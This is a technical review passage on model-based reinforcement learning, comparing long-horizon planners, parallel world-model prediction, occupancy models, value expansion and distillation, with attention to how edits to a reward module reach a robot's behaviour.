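V-JEPA 2-AC makes 8,000 predictions in 16 seconds, or one every 2 milliseconds. Its predictor has about 300 million parameters, roughly 350 times as many as TD-MPC2's world model, so a large batch of candidates can easily use the graphics card's full capacity. Beyond that point, extra candidates add to the planning time. If planning time grew in proportion to the horizon, choosing one action at H = 69 would take about 18 minutes.

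Navigation planners fall between these extremes. On an RTX 3090, the three versions of the planner in *InJePA* (2026) took 0.5 to 1.4 seconds per decision, and a competing planner, RAE-NWM, took 28 seconds. These speeds may suit a slow wheeled robot that can stop while it plans, but all are far too slow for 50 decisions a second.

### Spending less on the search

Carrying out several actions from each plan reduces the average computation per step. *Qantara* (2026) describes a planner that makes 180,000 passes through its predictor for one plan in Push-T, then acts for 25 steps before planning again, which averages 7,200 passes per step. The reward module still influences the choice of plan, but the robot can't correct for surprises until it plans again, and edits to the module have no effect until then.

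Goh and colleagues also reduce the number of plans. Their agent, Fast-TD-MPC, uses a small policy trained to copy the planner, and calls the planner only when the current latent state looks unfamiliar. On the Control Suite, one setting kept the average return at 823, about the same as full planning, with less than half the latency. A designer could use the saving for longer rollouts, although each call to the planner would still have to finish in time.

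This test for unfamiliar states has a serious gap for a designer who edits rewards, because changing the reward module doesn't make any state look unfamiliar. In familiar states, the small policy will keep acting on the old reward, and the planner that could respond to the edit won't run. The simplest solution would be to make the agent plan at every step after an edit until the policy has retrained.

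Other designs replace most of the search with learned proposals. The planner in *WA-JEPA* (2026) revises a single proposal in four stages and calls its world model four times. On Push-T, it needs about 51 billion arithmetic operations per plan, compared with 2,748 billion for LeWorldModel's search, and takes 32 milliseconds. However, its proposal network has much more influence than TD-MPC2's policy prior. If the best plan under an edited reward is of a kind that the network never proposes, four rounds of revision may not find it.

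A planner can also use gradients, which show how a small change to each action would affect the score. One backward pass through a rollout computes them for all H actions, so the planner needs fewer candidates. The planner in *LeWAM* uses five gradient steps and succeeded on 43 per cent of Push-T trials with goals 100 steps away, compared with 2.7 per cent for LeWorldModel. *LeWAM* also uses a different world model, so the gradients may not explain the whole improvement.

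The backward pass also takes time. In the laptop tests, the gradient-based planner took 24.6 milliseconds with ten candidates, while TD-MPC took 14.7 milliseconds with 100 candidates. Gradients let the reward module influence every action directly, but they can only improve a plan locally. If a penalty applies only on a strip of floor that no candidate reaches, the penalty's gradient is zero for every candidate.

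### Predicting a whole trajectory at once

Feng and colleagues attack the wait between steps. Their Parallel Predictive World Model (PPWM) predicts ten future states in one pass, with each state five actions after the last. It works as follows:

1. A small network reads the recent states and the planned actions, and produces a summary for each future step. The summary for step k includes only the actions that come before it.
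2. The model combines each summary with the current latent state and a code for how far ahead the step is.
3. A transformer processes all ten steps together. Each step can draw on the internal representations of earlier steps but not later ones.
4. The model converts the ten representations into ten predicted latent states.

The model can predict up to ten states at once because it doesn't use any of those predictions as input for the others. For longer plans, it predicts the first ten states, uses the last of them as the starting point for the next ten, and so on. A 69-step plan would need seven sequential passes per round of search instead of 69.

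Fast-LeWM, an earlier model, also predicts several future states in parallel from summaries of the planned actions. It differs mainly in that its representations of future states don't interact. Feng and colleagues compared both with LeWorldModel on four simulated tasks, using an A100 graphics card, 300 candidates, 30 rounds and ten steps.

| World model | Average planning time | Error over 15 steps, Push-T | Plans that ended in success, Push-T | Plans that ended in success, Reacher |
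|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 1,235.2 ms | 0.185 | 27.7% | 64.3% |
| Fast-LeWM | 475.8 ms | 0.105 | 28.7% | 35.0% |
| PPWM | 374.5 ms | 0.095 | 29.3% | 96.7% |

PPWM reduces the chain of predictions from 300 to 30 but is only 3.3 times faster, because each pass does more work and the planner still has to draw, score and sort its candidates. Fast-LeWM's predictor is the faster of the two parallel predictors, but its scoring rule makes extra calls to the model. For a robot that takes ten actions a second, each block of five actions lasts half a second. PPWM could replan once per block if encoding the images took less than about 125 milliseconds, but LeWorldModel would be far too slow.

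The better predictions didn't always produce better plans. PPWM halved LeWorldModel's error on Push-T but raised the success rate by less than two percentage points, which chance could easily explain. On Reacher the improvement was large. The planner carried out all 50 actions without taking a new observation, which makes accurate long predictions especially important.

All three planners score a plan by how close its predicted states come to the encoding of a goal image. They have no reward module or value network, so the tests don't show how an edited reward would affect them. PPWM outputs the intermediate states, so a designer could add a reward module that scores them all in parallel without changing the method. The reward share for a 50-action plan would be the same as for an ordinary rollout of that length.

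Parallel prediction therefore reduces the drawbacks of a longer planning horizon without handing any of the reward module's control to another learned quantity. It is limited by how many steps one pass can predict well. Feng and colleagues tried spans of 5, 10 and 15 steps, and 10 generally gave the lowest errors. Parallel prediction doesn't remove every source of compounding error, because mistakes in the internal representations can still spread from earlier steps to later ones.

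### Models that skip steps

A multi-step model predicts only the state after a block of k actions. LeWorldModel uses blocks of five, so a 70-action rollout takes 14 predictions. Skipping states saves computation and time, but the reward module can't score a state that the model doesn't predict. A plan could take a humanoid across a narrow forbidden strip of floor between two predicted states and receive no penalty.

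The usual remedy is a learned estimate of the total reward for the whole block. This estimate is in effect a small value network, and it also goes stale when the reward module is edited. But it is easier to repair than a full value network, because the designer can rescore stored experience with the edited module, add up the rewards in each block and retrain the estimate on those totals. The retraining involves no bootstrapping, so old values from beyond the block can't affect the new estimate.

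In their review of earlier work, Feng and colleagues note that direct multi-step prediction can improve accuracy when a model leaves out something important, but that a well-specified one-step model may learn more efficiently from the same data.

Temporal abstraction extends the idea to blocks of different lengths. *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) describes a widely used version, the option. An option is a skill, such as walking to a door, with its own policy and a rule for when to stop. The planner needs a model that predicts where each option ends and how much discounted reward the agent collects on the way.

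Suppose a humanoid has eight skills that each last 25 steps. A plan of three skills covers 75 steps, which gives the predicted rewards a share of 53 per cent at γ = 0.99. There are 512 such plans, so the agent can evaluate them all with 584 predictions, far fewer than TD-MPC2 makes to look three steps ahead.

The formal share overstates the reward module's control, though. If the planner uses learned totals for each skill in place of the module, those totals become outdated when the module is edited. The planner can also choose only among behaviors the skills already produce. If the humanoid learned all eight skills with the old reward and every one crosses the forbidden strip, the edited module can score all 512 plans as bad, but the planner has no better one to choose. For this reason, a designer could keep some ordinary rollouts in the search, at least for the first few steps.

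People can also divide a long task themselves. V-JEPA 2-AC plans only one step ahead, so people gave it three goal images for picking up an object and moving it: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final position. The robot pursued the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. It succeeded in 80 per cent of trials with a cup and 65 per cent with a box. It used no value network to work out how to reach the distant goal, and anyone could inspect the images, but somebody had to prepare them for each task.

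### Models of where the agent will spend its time

Occupancy models avoid most of the rollout. Instead of predicting the next state, such a model predicts a random future state, with nearer states more likely. For an action a in state s, the probability of drawing state x is

μ(x | s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_{t=0}^{∞} γ^t P(s_{t+1} = x | s, a).

P is the probability that the agent will be in state x after t + 1 steps if it takes action a now and then follows a fixed policy. The factor 1 − γ makes the total probability equal to 1. If the reward module scores the state that each action leads to, the value of the action is

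Q(s, a) = E[R(x)] / (1 − γ),

where E is the average over states drawn from μ. The planner draws future states, the reward module scores them, and the average gives a value for the entire future without a value network.

Janner, Mordatch and Levine (2020) introduced a generative version of this in *γ-Models*. During training, the program uses the next recorded state as the target with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise uses a state that the model itself predicts from that state. This is bootstrapping, so errors can spread as they do in a value network. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a model that puts 1 per cent of its probability on the wrong states can produce a value that is off by 1, the maximum reward for a single step.

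Long horizons are hard to learn this way, and a designer can instead train a model with a smaller discount factor, β, and chain its predictions. A model with β = 0.9 jumps ten steps ahead on average. After n jumps, suitably weighted, the reward module's share for constant reward is

1 − [(γ − β) / (1 − β)]^n.

An ordinary one-step world model has β = 0, so the share is 1 − γ^n. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.9, the share passes one half after seven jumps, compared with 69 single steps. A value network still estimates the value beyond the last jump. Later work has also made long jumps easier to learn directly. *Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother et al., 2025) reports accurate predictions at more than five times the horizon of earlier methods.

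A planner that samples future states at random needs many samples for each candidate plan to catch rare but important penalties, although it can draw them in parallel. If the forbidden strip accounts for 1 per cent of a plan's discounted future, 100 sampled states will miss it 37 per cent of the time.

Successor features replace the samples with averages. The designer chooses a list of features φ(x), such as speed or whether a foot is on the strip, and a network learns the expected discounted total of each feature under a policy. Barreto and colleagues (2017) developed the method in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. If the reward is a weighted sum w · φ(x), the value is w · ψ(s, a), where ψ contains the learned totals. When a weight in w changes, each value can be updated immediately with one multiplication per feature. But the reward has to be a weighted sum of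 the chosen features, so a penalty for stepping on the strip works only if the designer included a feature for it.

In the corridor, an agent with a stale value network needed a planning horizon of 78 steps to act on the edit and walk to the right exit.

Suppose an accurate occupancy model replaces the value network. The edited module now scores the left exit correctly at 1 wherever it appears in the future, so the agent has no reason to wait beside it. But the occupancy model predicts where the agent will go if it follows its old policy after the current action, and that policy never reaches the right exit. The agent therefore leaves through the left exit and collects 1.

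The agent can do better by planning H steps with the ordinary world model and using the occupancy model to estimate what follows. The required horizon then falls to 10, the first horizon at which the rollout reaches the right exit, and stays at 10 even if the left exit's original reward was 40.

With successor features, the agent could also store the predicted futures of several policies and follow whichever scores best under the new reward. If one of them already walks right, the agent needs no rollout. Barreto and colleagues proved that, with accurate predictions, choosing the best action across the stored policies does at least as well as following any one of them.

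In these designs the reward module scores every future state, but a separate learned model determines which states it scores. Unlike a value network, this model doesn't become outdated when the designer edits the reward. It does become outdated when the policy or the environment changes, and a planner can still exploit its errors. If the model wrongly predicts that an action leads to highly rewarded states, the agent will take the wrong action even though the module scores those states correctly. A designer can, however, compare the sampled states with the states the agent actually reaches.

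## Long rollouts in training, with a fast policy at run time

A designer can also run the long rollouts during training. The program rolls the world model forward for many steps, the reward module scores the predicted states, and a policy learns from the results. At run time, the agent passes each observation through the policy once and acts. Because the agent doesn't plan between actions, the rollouts can be as long as the world model's accuracy and the training budget allow.

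DreamerV3 already trains on short rollouts and uses a fast policy at run time. Experiments have given mixed results on whether much longer rollouts help, and the benefit seems to depend on how wrong the value network would be without them.

### Value targets made from imagined rewards

A value network's training target is normally one recorded reward plus the network's own estimate of the rest. Value expansion replaces this target with the total that a planner uses to score a plan, which is the predicted rewards over H steps plus the discounted value estimate at the end. A planner searches for actions and uses the total to decide the next one, while value expansion takes the actions from the current policy and uses the total to train the value network.

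*Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two uses of this total. Critic expansion uses it to train the value network. Actor expansion uses it to train the policy directly, by calculating how small changes to the policy would alter the total and adjusting the policy to increase it.

At run time, a planner with H = 3 and γ = 0.99 gets 3 per cent of its score from the reward module, however long it runs. In training, a value network is repeatedly trained on new targets, and each round carries the module's rewards further back from where they occur. If training converged perfectly for a fixed policy, the values would equal the true discounted sum of the module's rewards whether H was 1 or 300. A longer rollout reaches these values in fewer rounds and passes on less of the network's early error. The reward share of a single target is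 therefore a poor guide to how closely the finished policy follows the module.

### NEUBAY's rollouts of several hundred steps

The strongest evidence for long training rollouts comes from NEUBAY, an agent that Ni and colleagues trained offline, meaning on fixed datasets and without acting in the real environment until training was over. NEUBAY treats each of 100 world models as one possible version of the environment and looks for a policy that does well on average across them. It doesn't penalise unfamiliar actions or keep rollouts short, whereas most offline agents are deliberately pessimistic and do one or both.

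Training works as follows:

1. The program trains 128 world models on the dataset and keeps the 100 that predict held-out data best. Each model predicts both the next state and the reward.
2. It picks a random moment in the dataset and one of the models, and rolls that model forward under the current policy. The policy sees the whole history of states, actions and rewards up to that point.
3. At each step it measures how much the 100 models disagree. The rollout stops when the disagreement passes a threshold or the episode ends.
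4. It stores the rollout and updates the policy and value networks on a mixture of recorded and imagined steps.

The threshold is a quantile, ζ, of the models' disagreement on the dataset. With ζ = 0.9, a rollout stops once the models disagree more than they do on 90 per cent of the recorded state-action pairs; with ζ = 1, they must disagree more than on any recorded pair. The only other limit is the length of an episode. When disagreement ends a rollout, the value network still estimates the value of what would have followed.

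At ζ = 1, the 75th-percentile rollout ran for 64 to 512 steps in 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, and the longest ran for 256 to 1,000 steps. Many rollouts may have been much shorter than the 75th percentile.

Rollouts of this length depend on layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network so that their overall size stays fixed. NEUBAY's models predict the change in the state, and the normalization limits that change to √k‖W‖ per step, where k is the number of features in the last hidden layer and ‖W‖ measures the size of the output weights. Over H steps, the expected state can move at most H times that far. Without normalization, the predicted states in one test began to grow explosively after about ten steps. The limit prevents this, but predictions within it can still be wrong, so NEUBAY also needs the disagreement test.

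Ni and colleagues lowered ζ to test shorter rollouts. The scores below run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert, though a good agent can exceed 100. D4RL and NeoRL are standard collections of offline datasets. Adroit is a set of tasks for a robot hand, and in AntMaze a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. The last two rows leave out tasks on which NEUBAY scored nearly zero at every setting.

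| Tasks | ζ = 1 | ζ = 0.999 | ζ = 0.99 | ζ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| D4RL Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| D4RL AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

At ζ = 0.9, the score fell to 5 or below on 16 datasets. In these failures, the value networks predicted far more reward than the agent received. The comparison somewhat favours long rollouts, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings at ζ = 1 and kept them for the lower values. But retuning would have to raise the score by nearly 60 points to close the gap.

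The number of models matters too. With 20 models instead of 100, the D4RL locomotion average fell to 71.6, and with five it fell to 65.9.

Overall, NEUBAY scores below the best pessimistic agents. It averaged 80.1 on D4RL locomotion, against 83.6 for the strongest competitor, and 64.7 against 73.3 on NeoRL. On all six Adroit datasets it averaged 21.1, against 28.1 for the best competitor with a world model. It fell furthest behind on AntMaze, with 28.8 against 64.9. The mazes give a reward only at the goal, the robot's contacts are hard to predict, and the recordings cover only narrow corridors. NEUBAY still had the best average score on seven of the 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin.

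Some of NEUBAY's weak results came from its lack of pessimism. On one dataset from a hopping robot, it scored 54.2, and adding a penalty for disagreement raised the score to 105.8. A small penalty barely changed the D4RL locomotion average, and a large one reduced it to 57.4. Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by testing agents in the real environment. Their competitors did the same, but someone with only a dataset couldn't.

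### Why short rollouts fail on fixed data

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) identified a specific cause of the overestimation in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Offline agents start their rollouts from recorded states. If every rollout lasts k steps, some states can appear only at the last step, whatever the policy does. The program uses the value network's estimates for these states as targets, but it never rolls out from them, so it never corrects the estimates. Training the policy to seek high values then steers it towards whichever of these states the network overestimates.

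Sims and colleagues tested this by giving a leading pessimistic agent, MOBILE, the true dynamics in place of its learned model. Its scores fell below 20 on five of the six datasets for a hopping robot and a two-legged walker, although one would expect the true dynamics to improve them. On one walker dataset, the score fell from 115.2 to 7.7. MOBILE mostly kept its scores on a third simulated robot, HalfCheetah. MOBILE's penalty depends on uncertainty about the model, so a perfect model removed the penalty, which had been holding down the value estimates by accident.

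A smaller experiment is more striking for a designer who relies on the reward module. The agent moved a point around a plane, and training used the exact dynamics and reward function. Episodes lasted 30 steps, but training rollouts lasted only 10. The agent improved at first, then began to head for states whose values training had not corrected. Its final policy moved the point to an arbitrary spot at the edge of what the rollouts could reach, regardless of the reward function. Inserting the correct values for those edge states, which made up only 0.4 per cent of the states in training, solved the problem completely.

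Long rollouts are one remedy, because they discount the uncorrected estimate more heavily. Ni and colleagues show that if each update along a rollout leaves an error of at most δ, and the final estimate is wrong by ε, the error at the start is at most

δ(1 − γ^H) / (1 − γ) + γ^H ε.

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 100, the formula gives about 95 at H = 5 and 6 at H = 300. It compares the estimate with the true value inside the learned model, so it doesn't include the model's errors.

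Another remedy is to use pessimistic value estimates. Sims and colleagues trained a set of value networks and used the lowest estimate as the target. With the true dynamics and short rollouts, their agent scored well, between 86 and 107 on the six datasets for the hopper and walker. But the agent still relies on the value networks to evaluate the distant future, and the lowest-estimate rule makes it avoid states poorly covered by their training data, which may include states that score highly under an edited reward. Long rollouts instead use the reward module to score more of that future.

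MOReL, an older offline agent that Ni and colleagues discuss, gives the designer more control over the end of a rollout. When its models disagree too much, it replaces the value estimate with a large fixed penalty, which the designer can read and change. The drawback is that the agent tends to avoid unfamiliar states. MOReL has used rollouts of up to 500 steps.

### Diminishing returns with a perfect model

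Palenicek and colleagues got much less favourable results with agents that keep collecting experience as they learn. They used the simulator itself as the world model, which eliminates model error, and tested horizons of 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30. Their base agent was soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method that has no world model and gives a small bonus for varied actions. The five tasks ranged from balancing a pole to running on two legs.

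The first few steps usually helped, but performance peaked by H = 5. Critic expansion raised the final score over plain SAC by at most about 20 per cent with the perfect model, and by no significant amount with a learned model. It also did not help on four small Atari-style games, even with exact dynamics.

Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues found no clear trend in favour of the perfect model for critic expansion in an earlier version of the study, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They saw the modest advantage once they combined the results across tasks.

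Actor expansion did worse, and long horizons often made it fail. To adjust the policy, training has to trace each action's effect back through the whole rollout, and these effects can multiply from step to step. On HalfCheetah, the gradients exploded once H reached 3, even with the perfect model, so an accurate world model doesn't make this kind of training stable.

Palenicek and colleagues investigated why critic expansion levels off. Longer rollouts increased the variance of individual targets by orders of magnitude, because the policy chooses partly at random. But the same plateau appeared with a policy that makes no random choices, and when the program averaged 30 rollouts for each target. Changing the discount factor on one task made no difference either. The average target hardly changed with the horizon, because the value network already predicted the true return well and replacing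 part of its estimate with real rewards corrected little.

The horizons were short by NEUBAY's standards. Each target contained one recorded reward and H imagined ones. With constant reward and H = 30, these rewards made up 27 per cent of a target at γ = 0.99, and 80 per cent on HalfCheetah, where γ was 0.95. The plateau is therefore probably not due only to rollouts being too short to matter.

Palenicek and colleagues also compared critic expansion with Retrace, which needs no world model because it builds its targets from sequences of real steps in the replay buffer. An older policy chose the actions in those steps, so Retrace gives a sequence less weight when the current policy is less likely to choose them. If the current policy is half as likely as the older one to take each of five recorded actions, the weight falls to 1/32, and the target relies mostly on the value network again.

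Retrace learned about as fast as critic expansion with a learned model and added very little computation. On the hopper and walker tasks, a training run with H = 5 took 23 minutes with Retrace and five and a half hours with critic expansion in the simulator. With H = 30, Retrace took 40 minutes and critic expansion in the simulator took more than 30 hours. For an agent with plenty of fresh experience and a fixed reward, Retrace is the sensible choice.

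### How both results can be right

The main difference is whether the agent can find out that a value estimate is wrong. An agent that collects its own data tends to visit the states it overrates, receive less reward than it expected, and correct the estimate. An offline agent never gets that correction. TD-MPC2 falls between the two, because it collects new data but some of its overestimates persist.

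To limit overestimation, SAC takes the lower of two value estimates, and NEUBAY takes the lower of two drawn at random from ten. NEUBAY's short rollouts still failed. This kind of protection seems to be enough when new experience keeps correcting the values, but not when the dataset is fixed, so offline agents need stronger pessimism or longer rollouts.

The methods also differ in that NEUBAY stores its rollouts and trains on them as additional experience. Palenicek and colleagues left such methods out of their study because they thought these would clearly benefit from a perfect model. Storing the rollouts also greatly reduces the computation that long ones require, since the program can use each of them many times. NEUBAY generates 100 rollouts in parallel in about five seconds, and the training updates take up most of the time.

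An edit to the reward module could make long rollouts useful to an online agent again. Palenicek and colleagues found little benefit from them because the value network was already accurate for a fixed reward. After an edit, the network is accurate only for the old reward, so the case looks more like NEUBAY's. None of these experiments changed the reward during training, so this is a prediction. A simple test would be to edit the reward of a trained SAC agent, rescore its stored experience, and compare how quickly it recovers at H = 0 and H = 30.

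### Copying a planner and replanning on stored states

Value expansion uses rollouts to evaluate the current policy, while planner distillation uses them to search for better actions. The program runs the planner on many states, records the actions it chooses, and trains the policy to give those actions a high probability. MuZero similarly trains its policy on the number of times its search visits each move.

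Recorded plans go out of date as the networks improve, because they reflect an older value network and world model. Planning again from states in the replay buffer updates them. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025), or BMPC, adds this step to an agent like TD-MPC2. BMPC's policy learns to copy the planner, whereas TD-MPC2's policy prior learns from the value network. BMPC's planner also uses the policy's proposals in its search. Replanning for every training example would be very slow, so BMPC periodically replans for a small sample of stored states. It still plans when it acts, but a designer could drop that step and use the policy alone.

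Distillation makes long plans practical by limiting how many the program has to make. A humanoid that acts 50 times a second makes a million decisions in under six hours. Replanning once for each of a million stored states, with a 69-step planner that takes 150 milliseconds per plan, would take about 42 hours if done one state at a time. This work wouldn't delay the robot, and the program could spread it over many graphics cards.

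A policy trained to copy a planner also copies its weaknesses. If the planner plans only three steps ahead, the policy learns from scores that come almost entirely from the value network. The policy may also copy the planner poorly in states unlike any in the buffer, where the planner itself would still use the reward module to score the steps within its horizon. Distillation therefore suits a designer who has a good long-horizon planner that is too slow to run on the robot.

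### Editing the reward module after training

Once training ends, the policy no longer uses the reward module. A designer could add a penalty for stepping on the forbidden strip, reverse the sign of every reward, or delete the module, and the humanoid would run exactly as before.

In the corridor, a policy trained on the original rewards would keep walking to the left exit and collecting the reduced reward of 1 unless it was retrained. A planner with a horizon of 78 would turn right at once.

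Long rollouts can shorten the retraining. If the program could update every state exactly in each round, the error left over from the old reward would be multiplied by γ^H per round for a fixed policy. The table shows how many rounds it would take to reduce the error from 100 to 1 at γ = 0.99.

| Rollout length | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 459 |
| 3 | 153 |
| 15 | 31 |
| 69 | 7 |
| 300 | 2 |

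Real training updates only a sample of states and fits them imperfectly, so it needs far more updates than this. The policy also has to change, and long rollouts help less with that if they only follow the current policy. In the corridor, such a rollout quickly shows that the left exit is now worth 1, but it never goes right. Even if every round gave exact values for the current policy, the policy would switch to going right only one square per round, starting beside the right exit, and would not switch at the starting square until the tenth round.

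Distillation from a ten-step planner would take eight rounds if the program replanned from every square and trained the value network on the best scores. Each round extends the range over which the new rewards count by ten steps, and the required range is 78 steps. A 78-step planner would need only one round. Both calculations assume that the training data covers the whole corridor, but recordings of an agent that always walked left might contain nothing from the right-hand side.

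Ni and colleagues trained NEUBAY on one dataset in about 6 hours for the world models and 4.4 hours for the agent, with three runs sharing a graphics card. Editing the reward doesn't change how the environment behaves, so a designer could keep the state predictions and repeat only the agent's training. The designer would also have to separate the reward predictions from the world models, which predict states and rewards together, and rescore the stored steps with the new reward. A delay of a few hours may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that can stay switched off in the meantime, but not for one that has to keep working.

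NEUBAY may be an exception to the need for retraining, because its policy takes past rewards as input. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two slot machines, only one of which appears in the dataset. The trained policy tries the unknown machine a few times and stays with it if it pays better. Such a policy might also respond to an edited module if the module kept supplying its rewards at run time. But the policy has learned to adapt to unexpected rewards only where the models' predictions differed. If the dataset covered the forbidden strip well, all the models would have predicted that crossing it was harmless, and the policy would not have learned to respond to a penalty there.

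The delay does let a designer test a retrained policy before releasing it, whereas a planner acts on every edit immediately, even a mistaken one. If the faulty module from the earlier example overrated standing by a wall, tests might reveal this before a real humanoid went there. Until the new policy is ready, the designer could handle urgent corrections with a slower planner or a separate rule that blocks forbidden actions.

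Inspecting the module is also weaker evidence about a policy than about a planner. It shows what the policy was rewarded for in training, but the policy may have learned something else, as the point on the plane did with an exact reward function. A useful check is to run a long-horizon planner with the current module on a sample of stored states and compare its actions with the policy's. The horizon would need to be long enough that the final value estimate matters little, so that old values don't affect the comparison. Where the two disagree and the planner's action earns more reward in the real environment, the policy has not fully adapted to the current module.

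## Long-horizon planners against value-reliant agents in control tasks

The strongest planners on the standard control benchmarks look only three to six steps ahead, and at γ = 0.99 the value network supplies about 97 per cent of their scores. Published experiments therefore measure how much a little planning adds to learned values. A designer considering a longer horizon needs to know how a long-horizon planner compares with an agent that relies mainly on learned values, but we mostly have to infer how an agent would perform if its reward module supplied half the score.

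### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Most benchmarks give every agent the same number of environment steps, often a million. This limit makes sense for a physical robot, because each step takes time and wears out parts, but it can hide large differences in computation. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) timed four agents over a million steps of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

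| Agent | Plans when it acts | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | No | 10 hours |
| MR.Q with ten value networks | No | 16 hours |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 45 hours |
| MRS.Q | Yes | 53 hours |

MR.Q is a model-free agent that chooses actions with a learned policy instead of rolling out a world model. It learns to predict the next state and reward, but only to give its policy and value networks a useful description of the situation. MRS.Q, which Chang and colleagues built from MR.Q, adds TD-MPC2's three-step planner and ten value networks. Planning accounts for most of the extra time MRS.Q takes.

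A designer could train MR.Q from scratch four times in the 45 hours that TD-MPC2 takes. If a simulator supplies the experience, that allows the original training and a full retraining after each of three edits to the reward. On a physical robot, each retraining would need another million steps. The model-free MR.Q therefore has the advantage at equal computation when experience is easy to collect, but the planner, TD-MPC2, has it at equal experience when it learns more from each step.

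The gap in training time also depends on the software. Chang and colleagues switched off a compiler that speeds up this kind of program. Evers and colleagues measured 47 minutes per 100,000 decisions for their planner on an A100 graphics card, or less than eight hours per million. The ratio of 45 to 10 is not fixed, but the agents and tasks differ, so this comparison doesn't show that planning adds no training time.

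Comparing agents after the same number of environment steps can also be misleading. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, Chang and colleagues let TD-MPC2, BMPC and MRS.Q choose a new action at every step, while MR.Q repeated each action for two steps. The planners therefore made twice as many decisions in the same million steps. MR.Q scored slightly better when it repeated actions, so the repetition probably doesn't explain why it lost to MRS.Q.

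The choice of code can matter more than any of this. In *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report an average score of 1.04 for TD-MPC2 on five tasks from Gym, a standard collection of simulated robots, where 1 is the score of the older model-free agent TD3. Chang and colleagues report 0.41 on the same five tasks. The higher figure comes from earlier experiments that used a separate version of TD-MPC2 for tasks that can end early, as when a robot falls, while Chang and colleagues used one version for every task. On the Gym humanoid, the scores are 6,071 and 297 respectively. Any claim about how far model-free agents outperform planners on Gym therefore depends a great deal on which version of the planner was tested.

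A comparison of planners and value-reliant agents needs a separate limit on computation per decision, set by how fast the robot has to act. If the designer expects to edit the reward module, the comparison also has to change the task after training. Benchmarks nearly always test an agent on the reward it trained on, which favors value-reliant agents because their value networks have had all of training to adapt to that reward.

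### How much search adds to MuZero

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick and colleagues removed parts of MuZero's search to separate the uses of planning. They used eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small maze game called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three Control Suite tasks (acrobot, cheetah and humanoid). The full agent ran 10 to 150 simulations per search, depending on the task.

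In the next table, 0 is the score of an untrained policy and 100 is the score of the full agent. Each figure is a median across the tasks.

| Where the agent uses the full search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere; one-step lookahead supplies the training targets | 46.7 |
| Training targets only | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7 |
| Both of these uses | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100 |

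Most of the benefit of search came during training, when it gave the policy better actions to copy and led the agent into more useful situations to learn from. After training, the policy alone did nearly as well as the search, except on Acrobot and Go, where searching during evaluation brought large gains. On the seven tasks other than Go, searching during evaluation added 7.4 percentage points.

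Deeper search made little difference in most tasks. Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or left it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations the same. Policies that learned from two-step trees performed reasonably well even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees helped in Sokoban, Go, Ms. Pacman and Acrobot, but hurt performance in Minipacman.

More search after training didn't reliably help either. With 625 simulations per move, the median score fell 4.7 points below the full agent's normal level, possibly because errors in the learned model built up. When the true simulator replaced the learned model, the median rose about 2 points above that level instead. The score on Ms. Pacman more than doubled, though the search could then also use information normally hidden from the agent, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

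These results are good evidence that shallow planning is often enough when the reward stays the same, but weaker evidence against long rollouts for a designer who wants control. MuZero's value network had already learned the reward used in the tests, so a deeper search had little to correct. The value network also remained part of the score however deep the search went.

This reliance on learned values can be fragile. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search, which expands every action at one depth before going deeper and does not use the policy prior. Performance collapsed, even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, a five-simulation search tries each action once and picks the one that leads to the highest value, yet this did much worse than following the prior. The likely cause is that the value network was badly wrong about actions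 the agent seldom took, which may be the same actions an edited reward calls for.

*Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compared decision-time planning, which plans before each action, with background planning, which uses a model to improve the policy or value estimates. Background planning did better in the classical forms of both methods. In modern forms with neural networks, decision-time planning did as well or better, both when the agent was still learning and when it had to transfer to a new task.

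Alver and Precup's result is compatible with MuZero's. A simple decision-time planner improves on the same base policy at every step and then discards the improvement. Modern planners keep it, because the networks that guide the search are trained on its results. Some of the apparent advantage of planning at the moment of action may therefore come from having trained with a planner. Alver and Precup's experiments were small illustrations, so they can't show how much each contributes on a difficult robot task.

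### Three-step planners and the best model-free agents

Adding a planner to a good model-free agent can make it much worse. Chang and colleagues gave MR.Q the same planner that TD-MPC2 uses, with a horizon of 3. The two agents' world models predicted the next three states with comparable error, but planning improved TD-MPC2 on 12 of 17 tasks and MR.Q on only one.

The next table gives average scores after a million steps. Gym scores are relative to TD3, and the others are returns divided by 1,000. BMPC is an agent similar to TD-MPC2, with a policy that learns to copy its planner. SimbaV2 is a model-free agent that keeps large networks stable by limiting the size of their weights and internal features.

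| Agent | Plans when it acts | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench without hands | HumanoidBench with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with a planner | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
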